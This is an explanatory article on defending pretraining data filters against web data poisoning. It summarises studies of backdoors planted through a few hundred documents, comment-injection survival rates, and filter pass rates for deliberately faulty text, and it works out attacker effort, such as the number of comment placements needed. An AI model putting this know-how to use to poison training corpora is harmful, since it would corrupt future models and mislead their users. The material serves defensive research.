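# Hardening pretraining data filters with classifier ensembles, random or secret thresholds, certified robustness and human review

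## How a pretraining filter decides, and how to count an attacker's effort

In pretraining, the first stage of making a large language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. Most of that text comes from the public web, usually through Common Crawl, an archive that has collected website snapshots since 2007. Much of the archive is spam, menus, duplicated boilerplate and gibberish, so developers use a data filter, a chain of rules and classifiers, to select which crawled documents enter the pretraining corpus.

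Developers built pretraining filters to get better models for less computing time. But anyone can publish on the web, so someone who wants a future model to learn something harmful can plant text where a crawler may collect it. This is called data poisoning, and it makes the filter a security barrier, which it was not designed to be. A developer could strengthen that barrier by combining differently trained classifiers, making the cut-off score random or secret, proving that a decision survives a certain number of edits, or sending doubtful documents to human reviewers. All of these methods discard some good text and make the attacker work harder. Both effects can be calculated once it is clear how the filter reaches a decision.

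### One page on its way into a corpus

When a crawler saves a blog post about bicycle repair with a few reader comments underneath, it stores the page as HTML, and the first step is to extract the plain text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used an extraction tool called Resiliparse to build a public pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Models trained on properly extracted text scored at least 2.5 points higher on the paper's main set of benchmarks than models trained on the text versions that Common Crawl supplies. Extraction removes navigation bars and similar page elements, but reader comments often stay in because the extractor treats them as ordinary text.

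The next step is a set of rules that a few lines of code can check, such as blocklists of web addresses and limits on document length and repetition. These rules don't check whether the bicycle advice is correct. To find such rules, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, collected more than fifty simple statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text, looked for those on which the samples differed, and set cut-offs where the worse sample dominated. One resulting rule drops a page if a tenth or more of its characters are in duplicated lines, and another drops it if two thirds or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together with a third rule, on punctuation, these removed about 22% of tokens. Penedo and colleagues did not adopt a stricter punctuation rule used for C4, an older corpus, because it alone would have removed around 30% of tokens.

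A language identifier then estimates the probability that the page is in English. FineWeb and the pipeline described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, both require a probability of at least 0.65. Deduplication removes near-copies; FineWeb's version targets documents that are at least 75% similar and keeps one from each cluster. The order of these steps varies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes language identification, then rules, then deduplication as typical, while the Olmo 3 pipeline applies its rules before its language check.

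The remaining documents go to a learned classifier, usually a quality classifier, which is a small model that scores a document for usefulness as training text. Some pipelines also include a toxicity classifier; the older Dolma corpus had one, alongside toxicity rules. Developers want high scores for quality but low scores for toxicity, so it is easier to describe both filters by what they admit. A quality filter admits a document whose score is at or above the threshold, and a toxicity filter admits one whose score is below it. "Admit" then has the same meaning for every classifier, which matters when a developer combines several under one rule.

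Developers set the threshold in different ways. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents. Penedo and colleagues used a fixed score of 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 for an educational subset called FineWeb-Edu. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reuses the publicly downloadable classifier from *DataComp-LM* with a published threshold of 0.03311014, which keeps about 65.6% of the web text from the model's main pretraining stage.

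Newer pipelines have partly moved away from a single cutoff. *Olmo 3* drops the bottom 40% of documents by quality within each topic and repeats the better ones more often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows the same approach and sets repeat rates along a curve over twenty quality tiers. A rejected document is one with a repeat rate of zero, so there is still a threshold at the bottom of the range. But a planted passage on a highly rated page could now enter training several times.

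### Two kinds of classifier

*DataComp-LM* uses a fastText classifier, a type that Joulin, Grave and colleagues introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) as an alternative to neural networks that needs less compute. A table gives every word, and optionally every short run of words, a vector. To score a document, fastText averages its vectors and feeds the average to a linear classifier, which computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) points out that this conversion never changes the ranking of the classes, so comparing the linear scores is enough.

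With only two classes, "good" and "ordinary web", this has a simple consequence. Each word contributes a fixed number c, positive if the word is more typical of the good examples and negative if it is less so, and the document's underlying score is the plain average:

score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

The reported probability increases with this average, so setting a threshold on one also sets a threshold on the other. Word order affects the probability only through the short word runs.

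The numbers c depend on the training examples. Li and colleagues trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were a random sample of web pages that had already passed the rules. The other half were the "good" class, a mix of instruction-and-answer data and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Using more conventional good examples, such as Wikipedia, lowered results on the same benchmarks by at least 3.5 points. So the score measures resemblance to a chosen reference set, not truth. Zhang and colleagues note that curation pipelines rely heavily on the assumption that surface quality reflects content.

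The other common type is a small transformer, the neural network architecture behind language models, with a scoring head on top. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a large model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate 460,000 web pages for educational value. They then took an existing small transformer that turns text into vectors, froze it, and trained only a linear layer on top to reproduce the ratings. The raw score is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 5, so a page needs a raw score of roughly 2.5 to meet a threshold of 3. On 50,000 held-out pages, this classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 82%, treating Llama's ratings as correct.

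A transformer takes context into account, which averaged word vectors cannot do, but it needs far more compute. Scoring 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, whereas Joulin and colleagues used fastText to classify half a million sentences in under a minute on an ordinary processor. The extra compute does not reliably produce a better corpus. When Li and colleagues compared filtering methods at small scale, fastText scored 30.2 on their core benchmarks, against 27.2 for a classifier on neural text embeddings and 28.6 for asking a language model directly whether a page was helpful. However, *Beam Model Technical Report* puts its own classifier at 1.35 times the compute efficiency of the *DataComp-LM* one. FastText remains the baseline, and the best measurement of an attacker's chances used a classifier of that type.

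### What the attacker knows and needs

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly weak attacker, which is a sensible default to assume. This attacker can use the web like anyone else and can run publicly released filtering tools on draft text. The attacker cannot see the developer's training code, data or model weights, and does not know or control which pages the crawler will visit. Each placement (one attempt to put a document or passage where a crawler may collect it) therefore has only a chance of entering the corpus, and the attacker needs some number n of them to get in.

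The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, n, may stay nearly constant as the corpus grows. The natural guess had long been that n would grow too, which would make big models safe through dilution. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase does. Here the model was to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Adding 100 documents did not produce the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. At 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents were 0.00016%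 of the training tokens.

This result is striking but narrow. Producing gibberish on demand is about the simplest backdoor there is, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would persist through realistic post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The second limitation is less of a concern now, because Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that poison added during pretraining can survive clean post-training.

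Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data without filtering, so their figure of 250 counts only documents already admitted. An attacker on the open web first has to get documents collected and past the filter.

### From admitted documents to placements

Graf and colleagues developed HALFLIFE to estimate how likely it is that an outsider can add text to a web page and have it survive filtering. The method multiplies three probabilities: that the page lets outsiders add text, that the added text appears in the extractor's output, and that the resulting document survives filtering. They applied it to reader comments.

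They estimated the first probability by scanning 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For the second, they simulated the attack offline by replacing real comments in the stored pages with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The extractor's output contained the planted text 71.9% of the time. For the third, they ran the pages through the Olmo 3 pipeline. The rules passed 28.8% of pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the pages that were left, so 5.5% passed all three. Deduplication didn't change how many survived, presumably because each comment was on a different host page.

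The last column below applies these rates to a million sampled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment appears in extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Heuristic rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The chance of inclusion is then p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. An attacker who needs n documents in the corpus has to make on average

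placements = n / p

attempts. For 250 documents that is 250 / 0.0013, or about 192,000 sampled pages. (The product before rounding gives 186,000, a difference well inside the uncertainty of the inputs.) Because this is an average, an attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of reaching 250 would need about 11% more, assuming that placements succeed or fail independently.

But 192,000 overstates the number of placements needed, because it assumes the attacker picks pages blindly from the crawl. Nobody would do that, since 97% of those pages have nowhere to comment. For an attacker who tries only pages with comment sections, the first factor drops out and p rises to 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. The number of placements falls to 250 / 0.0395, or about 6,300, with no change to the filter. Selecting pages by other properties visible from outside could reduce the number further.

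Other factors could make the attack harder. Graf and colleagues did not try posting on real sites, and they warn that spam protection invisible in the stored HTML may block many comments. In their appendix's breakdown by platform, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems accept posts from people without an account. They also measured only one pipeline, whose thresholds vary by topic. Another developer's filter could be stricter or laxer. The figure of 6,300 attempts is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

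The right value of n is also uncertain. The poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment is about 50, and it is not known whether 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 long documents. Graf and colleagues also trained models on comment-style poison, but their goal was to make a model prefer one company or product to a rival. At the lowest dose they tried, 0.001% of training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's choice 63.7% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model, and post-training removed most of that gap. The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose is roughly 10,000 comments, or something like 260,000 attempts on pages with comment sections. A lower dose might also have worked. The result shows that n depends on what the attacker wants, and that 250 is one measured value.

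### The host page decides

In HALFLIFE, replacing a page's natural comments with an attacker's had surprisingly little effect on whether the page survived filtering. Pages with their natural comments survived 7.2% of the time, and the same kind of pages with planted comments survived 5.5% of the time. Graf and colleagues do not regard the difference as significant.

Because it scores the page. With fastText the effect follows directly from the averaging. Suppose the host page has H words with an average contribution h, and the comment has C words with an average contribution c. The score of the whole is

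(H·h + C·c) / (H + C)

For example, a 37.5-word comment added to a 1,000-word page carries 3.6% of the weight in the page's score, and the original text carries the other 96.4%. Suspicious or polished wording in the comment can therefore do little to move the page across the threshold, so whether the filter keeps the comment depends mostly on the text around it.

In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 revised planted comments over several rounds with feedback from the filter, but the comments' survival rate did not improve significantly. This fits the explanation that the choice of page mostly determines whether a comment survives.

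The transformer classifier behind FineWeb-Edu reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a developer has to decide how to score a longer page. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) split each text into chunks, scored every chunk and averaged the results, which dilutes a comment's effect on the score in much the same way. Scoring only the opening of a page would be worse, since the classifier would never see a comment at the bottom.

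This limits what a better classifier can achieve. Making the classifier harder to fool helps somewhat when the attacker writes the whole document, because it is scoring the attacker's own text. But when the attacker adds 40 words to someone else's article, the classifier is mostly scoring the article, and even an excellent one will let it through. Graf and colleagues suggest dealing with this earlier in the pipeline, by having the extractor strip comments out or by filtering them separately. That seems right, and it would help any classifier that came afterwards. It would not stop poisoning tools that generate entire documents, however. Such tools are already running on the open web, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of these documents get through public pipelines.

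### Pricing a defense

To compare defenses it takes one number for what the developer loses and one for what the attacker has to do.

The first is clean loss, the share of good, unpoisoned text that a defense discards beyond what the undefended filter discards. The second is the effort factor, the number of placements needed with the defense divided by the number needed without it. Both come from pass rates, the share of a given kind of document that the filter admits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary filter admits 600 of every 1,000 good documents and 40 of every 1,000 planted ones, and that a hardened version admits 540 and 10:

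Clean loss: (600 − 540) / 1,000 = 6%.
Effort factor: (250 / 0.01) / (250 / 0.04) = 25,000 / 6,250 = 4.

The effort factor is the old pass rate for planted documents divided by the new one. The 250 cancels out of the second line, so a developer can measure the factor without knowing how many documents a backdoor takes. The chances of injection and capture also cancel, provided the defense doesn't affect those steps. A defense with a factor of 4 therefore multiplies both the 192,000 blind attempts and the 6,300 targeted ones by four. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and adjusts to it, will choose different text or different hosts, so the developer has to measure the new pass rate on those choices. A factor measured on the earlier attack can greatly overstate how much effort the defense adds.

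Measuring clean loss requires a separate judgment of which documents are good, because by the filter's own scores everything it rejects is bad. Penedo and colleagues treated a large model's ratings as the truth. Li and colleagues trained models on the filtered text and compared their benchmark results. Tightening the cut from the top 20% of documents to the top 10% halved the admitted text but raised the core score from 38.7 to 41.0, so discarding more text helped at that scale, with a vast pool to draw on. The same 6% loss would matter more to a developer short of text, for instance one working in a smaller language.

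## What a single filter lets through and what it throws away

A defense is worth adding only if it improves on the filter a developer already runs, so we first need to know how much that filter lets through. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, have made the fullest measurements of this for public pipelines. They tested material that some website owners already feed to AI crawlers.

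### Faulty text in four public pipelines

Their main test material came from Poison Fountain, a web service that answers every request with a new piece of text or code, often containing deliberate errors. Website owners who object to AI training can forward crawlers' requests to it. In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses, of which 968 were text and 1,003 were code. Three annotators read a sample of 322 and found at least one defect in 68% of them. Some stated false facts, including one that reported on a baseball team that does not exist. Others called functions that don't exist, misused real ones, or contained broken logic. The annotators found no defect in the rest of the sample, so the pass rates below describe Poison Fountain's output as a whole, which may include documents without errors.

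The study also covered two crawler tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in endless generated pages. Nepenthes fills its pages with Markov text, which picks each word based on the words just before it, so the paragraphs are meaningless even though individual phrases read normally. Iocaine's pages contain only titles, metadata and links. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues sampled 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl responses and 2,000 unfiltered source files from GitHub. Because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, they added 2,000 real technical documents of matching length from seven open-source projects.

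They ran all of this through reproductions of four published pipelines. C4's pipeline uses simple line rules and a blocklist of words. FineWeb's has more rules but no learned quality classifier. DCLM-Baseline, the pipeline from *DataComp-LM*, applies rules and then a fastText quality classifier. StarCoder2's pipeline handles source code.

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain output admitted | Genuine material admitted | Poison documents needed to get 250 in |
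|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% | about 270 |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 55.3% | about 490 |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 0.3% | about 1,900 |
| DCLM-Baseline (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 250,000 |

The genuine material is raw GitHub source in the first row and technical documentation in the others. The last column estimates how many documents a crawler would have to collect for 250 to pass the filter, which is 250 divided by the pass rate. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents produced a backdoor. Poison Fountain does not try to plant that backdoor, so the column is only a reference point. The bottom figure is based on about one document out of 968 passing the filter and could easily be several times too high or too low.

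For code, the filter barely hinders an attacker, who would need only about 7% more documents than with no filter. Filtering also barely changed the defect rate, which was 66.5% in the audited code before filtering and 65.2% in the code that passed. StarCoder2's pipeline removes near-duplicates, auto-generated files and files with overly long lines, but these problems aren't unusually common in Poison Fountain's code. That code is syntactically valid 99.7% of the time, and only 3.0% of its imports fail to resolve, against 10.0% in The Stack, a curated corpus of real code. However, Zhang and colleagues were testing what would happen if this code reached public repositories, and did not observe it there.

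The text results depend heavily on the pipeline. FineWeb admits 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 33.2% of the crawled pages that pass the language check, so it admits ordinary English pages at about two and a half times the rate. It admits only 8.7% of raw Common Crawl, but only 28.1% of that sample is in English.

There is some evidence that these reproductions match what happens in practice. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 crawls held 36 Nepenthes pages, and Zhang and colleagues found one of them in the FineWeb documents from those crawls. Their reproduced pipeline admits 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, which would be about one in 36. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl also stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that serve this kind of output, but the released FineWeb corpus ends in mid-2025, too early to include them.

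### Why the classifier was not what stopped the text

When Zhang and colleagues scored the documents with DCLM-Baseline's quality classifier alone, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text passed the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. On its own, the classifier would have admitted the poison nearly four times as often as ordinary web pages, so DCLM-Baseline's 0.1% is not evidence that the classifier is good at recognising poison.

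This is probably because text about how to use software closely resembles the instructions and Reddit explanations that the classifier was trained on as "good" examples.

An older and much cruder rule accounts for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain text. It comes from the pipeline for Gopher, an earlier language model, and requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter. Technical documentation tends to fail, whether or not it is correct, because it is full of numbers, operators and brackets.

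FineWeb uses the same letter rule but still admits 13.0%. The gap between 13.0% and 0.1% suggests that the rule and the classifier reject different documents. FineWeb admits only 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text that resembles documentation, so most of what it admits must be other kinds of text, such as imitation news. News-style text has few symbols, so it passes the letter rule, but it presumably scores low on a classifier built from explanations and answers. If so, the two stages together happen to stop nearly everything.

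Iocaine's pages are lists of titles and links, and 89.7% of them score above the DCLM threshold when the classifier is applied to them directly. In the full pipeline, none of them reaches the classifier, because the language check removes 93.9% and the rules remove the rest. A classifier's scores are only informative on the kind of text that the earlier stages normally leave for it, so a developer who loosens those stages can't assume that the classifier will catch what they would have removed.

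### Judging form and judging truth

Every stage described so far filters documents by their form, meaning their wording, layout and style. None of them checks whether a document's claims are true.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, give a convenient example of false text: "The capital of France is Copenhagen." The fastText formula shows what happens when someone makes that substitution in an otherwise accurate article. If a page has N words, replacing one word changes the score by

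(c_new − c_old) / N

where c is each word's fixed contribution. On a 500-word page the score moves by one five-hundredth of the difference between "Copenhagen" and "Paris". (Short word runs add a few more terms of the same size.) Whether it moves up or down depends on which city is more typical of the classifier's good examples.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored Poison Fountain's text slightly higher than FineWeb's, with averages of 1.21 and 1.14, even though it is a transformer and reads words in context. Both averages are far below the threshold of 3, so it would reject most of either corpus. Poison Fountain's text also does better on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Some pipelines discard text with high perplexity as garbled, and Poison Fountain's median was 31, against 42 for FineWeb.

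Any filter that scores how text is written will pass fluent false text about as often as true text written in the same way. The pass rate for false text should therefore be compared with the rate for similar true text. DCLM-Baseline, for example, admits almost no Poison Fountain text, but it admits almost no genuine documentation either.

Formatting can also determine whether meaningless text passes a filter. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the page layout of a home-made tarpit, filled it with Markov text, and varied one layout feature at a time. Changing one small formatting property raised survival under FineWeb from 16.4% to 91.9%. DCLM's classifier rejected every page in both versions, so a learned classifier can catch nonsense that rules miss, at least for this corpus.

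Some poison is easy to catch, such as the text that *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) plants in a dataset so its owner can show that someone trained a model on it. The text teaches a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, even though neither appears in the data. The method starts from random tokens and adjusts them until training on them would push the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair. It worked on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned.

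That procedure does not reward readable text, so the result is a string of word fragments, stray punctuation and repeated names. When Bouaziz and colleagues ran an NVIDIA quality classifier over the poisoned data, it marked every poison as low quality because the text was so strange. The researchers had not tried to disguise it, and they warn that later versions could be harder to spot.

Older attacks on readable text fit the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues filtered poisoned documents from three published attacks, along with the clean original of each. Survival rates for the two versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often. One of these attacks replaces short refusals with full answers, and the filtering rules favour longer, more fluent text.

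Judging whether a page is true requires evidence from outside it, such as a list of functions that exist, a test run of the code, or knowledge of where the page came from. Zhang and colleagues recommend such checks. They also point out that people on Reddit had openly named all three captured sites, so a developer could have blocked them without analysing their text.

### Good text that the rules remove

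The same filters discard most of the text they process. Mohri and colleagues found that the English check alone leaves 28.2% of the tokens in the *DataComp-LM* pool. The full set of rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus that DCLM-Baseline builds on, leaves 13%, and deduplication and the quality classifier reduce that to 2.1%. Much of the discarded text is in other languages, duplicated or worthless, but a developer would want some of it.

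Technical documentation is the clearest case. FineWeb admits 0.3% of the genuine documentation in the study by Zhang and colleagues, or about six documents in 2,000, again because of the letter rule. C4's pipeline, which lacks that rule, admits 55.3%. FineWeb blocks fake documentation by discarding nearly all documentation, and it admits a smaller share of the genuine kind (0.3%) than of the fake (1.6%). Seven projects are a small sample, and documentation with fewer symbols might pass more often, but the choice of projects alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

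In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) measured how much high-quality web text conventional filters discard. They used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to identify 127 billion high-quality tokens in 13 snapshots of Common Crawl. A conventional set of rules and a perplexity filter removed 18.1% of those tokens, leaving 104 billion.

Su and colleagues tested whether the rules were right to discard text that the classifier scored highly. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. When they applied the rules to everything, the model scored 54.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When they exempted the high-scoring text, it scored 57.5. The average on their other benchmarks barely changed (60.9 and 60.6). Each setting had only one training run, so part of the MMLU gain may be noise, but there is no sign that the discarded text was harmful.

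Su and colleagues therefore adopted the exemption for their corpus, which makes sense if the only goal is a better model. It is worrying for security, though, because it switches off the rules for the documents that a classifier scores highly. If a developer gave the same exemption to everything above the DCLM threshold, the pass rate for Poison Fountain's text would rise from 0.1% towards 42.6%, and the number of documents needed to get 250 in would fall from about 250,000 to about 590. *Nemotron-CC* uses a different combination of classifiers, so its figure would differ. Still, the rule that wrongly discards good documentation is also the main thing keeping bad documentation out, so a developer can't remove it to recover the good documents without also letting in bad ones.

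### What a lost token is worth

Throwing away good text does little harm while there is plenty more to replace it. Once a developer runs out of new text, the alternative is to train on the same text for more than one epoch, or full pass through the data.

Heavily filtered corpora contain less distinct text than their token counts suggest. Su and colleagues report that removing near-duplicates shrinks DCLM-Baseline from 3.8 trillion tokens to about 1 trillion, and FineWeb-Edu from 1.3 trillion to about 0.2 trillion. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on that many tokens from DCLM-Baseline alone would see each distinct passage about 15 times on average, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu alone about 75 times.

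The standard result on repetition comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They compared models trained for the same total number of tokens on different amounts of unique text. For a few epochs, repeated text worked almost as well as fresh text. Repetition kept giving meaningful gains up to around 16 epochs, after which the returns fell very quickly.

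Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put a price on each repeat. Suppose a model trains on U unique tokens for several epochs, D tokens in all. Let U_eq be the amount of fresh text that would give the same result in a single pass. Then

value of a repeated token = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

A value of 1 means that repeated text is as useful as new text, and 0 means that it is useless. As an invented example, suppose that training for five epochs on 1 trillion tokens works as well as training once on 3 trillion fresh tokens. The 4 trillion repeated tokens then contribute as much as 2 trillion fresh ones, so the value is 0.5.

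In their experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token, so repeating data once loses little value. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. These results don't really conflict with the 16-epoch limit, because that limit marks the later point where further passes add little.

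Chai and Xiong also found a simple rule for how much repetition hurts compared with fresh text. The extra loss (a measure of prediction error) grows roughly in proportion to z^1.07, where

z = (epochs − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

The rule gives a rough estimate of how much a defense harms a model that is already trained on repeated data. In the invented example above, suppose the defense discards another 10% of the unique text and the developer keeps the training run the same length. The model then needs 5.6 epochs over 0.9 trillion tokens, which raises z by 27% and the penalty from repetition by about 29%. The penalty may still be small if the developer has a lot of unique text for each parameter. Chai and Xiong fitted the rule on models with at most 361 million parameters, so applying it to large models is an extrapolation.

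Discarding good text can also weaken security. If a defense removes good text but leaves fluent poison in place, and the training run stays the same length, the model trains on each remaining poisoned document more often. Ten passes over one poisoned document may or may not be as effective as one pass over each of ten, but the extra exposure is unlikely to help the developer.

Other work suggests that strict filtering loses some of its advantage in longer training, even before repetition sets in. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared 7-billion-parameter models trained on text from an already cleaned pool of 24 trillion tokens with models trained on a selected top 10% of it. The models trained on the selected text scored 4.9 points higher on a set of ten benchmarks after 140 billion training tokens, but only 1.7 points higher after 1.4 trillion.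 The study also found that the best filtering rate becomes less strict as computing power grows. Discarding 90% still helped at both lengths, so the results concern how strictly to filter, not whether to filter.

Mohri and colleagues argue that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter at all. They trained models on a random sample of 670 million Common Crawl tokens and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the larger models once they had trained for long enough.

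Unfiltered text needs a lot of computing to catch up with filtered text, and it needed more epochs when the samples were larger. Extrapolating to the whole 240-trillion-token pool, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10^26, some 2,000 times less. For now, developers have good reason to filter, but less reason to filter harshly than small experiments suggest.

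Mohri and colleagues make one important exception to their argument, for false content that looks identical to high-quality text. They expect a model of any size to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads this often enough. They consider such text rare, and in a quick check of pages related to exam questions, supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by at least ten to one. But their pool ends before 2023, so it predates both Nepenthes and Poison Fountain. If they are right, large models can cope with much of the junk that filters remove but will still be harmed by the fluent falsehoods that filters let through.

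### Which text disappears first

A filter discards more text from some groups than from others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 finding by Gururangan and colleagues that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit favour text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. It also cites a 2024 study by Lucy and colleagues, which found that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics. The 2022 finding, the best-known evidence, describes an earlier generation of classifiers. Current ones use other reference sets and may have other biases, but any score that measures resemblance to chosen examples will favour people who write like those examples.

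Blocked-word lists have similar problems. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language, the group of English varieties spoken in many Black American communities, is often underrepresented and misrepresented in current open corpora. It cites a 2021 finding by Dodge and colleagues that C4's list removes this language disproportionately. The list can also reject text for its scientific vocabulary. When Zhang and colleagues ran C4's pipeline on Markov text derived from nineteenth-century scientific prose, the list rejected about half of the pages because they mentioned sexual selection, a standard topic in evolutionary biology.

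*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filtering methods and found that quality filters leave most toxic content in place, so these losses do little to make the data safer. The filters also affected mentions of men the most, and the removal of harmful content could not explain this difference because most of the toxic text stayed.

A filter that learns what is normal from the corpus itself is especially likely to discard text in languages that are rare in that corpus. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a filter that needs very little compute. It looks up how common each token is in the whole corpus, computes the average and spread for every document, and discards documents whose values are far from the median. When they mixed Chinese Wikipedia articles into an English corpus, at 1% of the amount of English text, the filter classed nearly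 all the Chinese text as noise. It began to accept the Chinese text as its share grew, although the articles were of the same quality throughout.

Seo and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a model can't learn a language from a handful of documents and might as well skip them. That is reasonable for a developer who wants an English model, but in a model meant to cover many languages, the languages with the least text lose the largest share of it and have the least left to repeat in training. A 6% loss of clean text could be spread evenly across the data or include nearly all the text in one small language, so a developer has to measure the loss separately for each group of texts that matters.

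## Combining differently trained classifiers

The quality classifier from *DataComp-LM* (the DCLM classifier) scores faulty technical text above ordinary web pages, so adding a second classifier seems worthwhile. Some developers already score every document with several classifiers. Whether this hinders an attacker depends on the rule for combining their scores into one decision and on whether the classifiers fail on the same documents.

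### Three rules and their arithmetic

Suppose a filter has three classifiers, each with its own threshold. The all-must-admit rule keeps a document only if every classifier admits it. The any-may-admit rule keeps it if at least one does, and the majority rule keeps it if two do. If each classifier admits a share p of all documents, and their decisions are independent, the filter keeps these shares:

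All-must-admit: p³
Majority: 3p²(1 − p) + p³
Any-may-admit: 1 − (1 − p)³

With p at 10%, that comes to 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%.

The all-must-admit rule's apparent strength here comes with a corpus a hundredth of the usual size, which few developers could train a model on. A fairer comparison fixes the amount of text kept. To keep 10% overall under the all-must-admit rule, each classifier has to admit 46.4%, the cube root of 0.1.

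Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that an attacker tailors a document to one of three classifiers. That classifier always admits it, while the other two treat it like a randomly chosen web page. A filter using only the targeted classifier would have a pass rate of 1 for this document, so the effort factor in the last column is 1 divided by the document's chance of passing the combined filter.

| Rule | Kept if each classifier admits 10% | Share each must admit to keep 10% overall | Chance for the tailored document at 10% overall | Effort factor |
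|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-must-admit | 0.1% | 46.4% | 21.5% | 4.6 |
| Majority | 2.8% | 19.6% | 35.3% | 2.8 |
| Any-may-admit | 27.1% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0 |

A factor of 4.6 is a real gain, but far below the factor of 100 that the all-must-admit rule would give if every threshold stayed at 10%. The any-may-admit rule gives no protection in this case, because the attacker needed only the one classifier.

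Real classifiers are never fully independent, but however their decisions are related, the all-must-admit rule can't admit more than its strictest classifier would alone, and the any-may-admit rule can't admit less than its most lenient one would. If the thresholds stay the same, adding a classifier can therefore make an attack harder but not easier under the all-must-admit rule, and easier but not harder under the any-may-admit rule.

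That guarantee disappears once the developer loosens the thresholds to recover lost text, and a bias that the classifiers share can then make things worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the DCLM classifier alone admitted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and 11.2% of real English pages. If a second, independent classifier had the same rates, requiring documents to pass both would admit 18.1% of the poison and 1.3% of the real pages. The attacker would need 2.3 times as many placements, but a poisoned document would be 14.5 times as likely to get in as a real page, up from 3.8 times with one classifier. A developer who then lowered both thresholds until the corpus was back to its old size could easily end up with more poison than before.

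### An ensemble built for yield

Nemotron-CC shows how a large developer combines classifiers. Su and colleagues wanted more good text, objecting that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers each select only around a tenth of the available tokens, too few for very long training runs.

Su and colleagues' ensemble combines the DCLM classifier with two small transformers. Both transformers were trained on the same 460,000 web pages as FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but one used educational ratings from Mixtral 8x22B and the other used ratings from Nemotron-340B. The researchers left out the FineWeb-Edu classifier for licensing reasons, because its ratings came from Llama 3.

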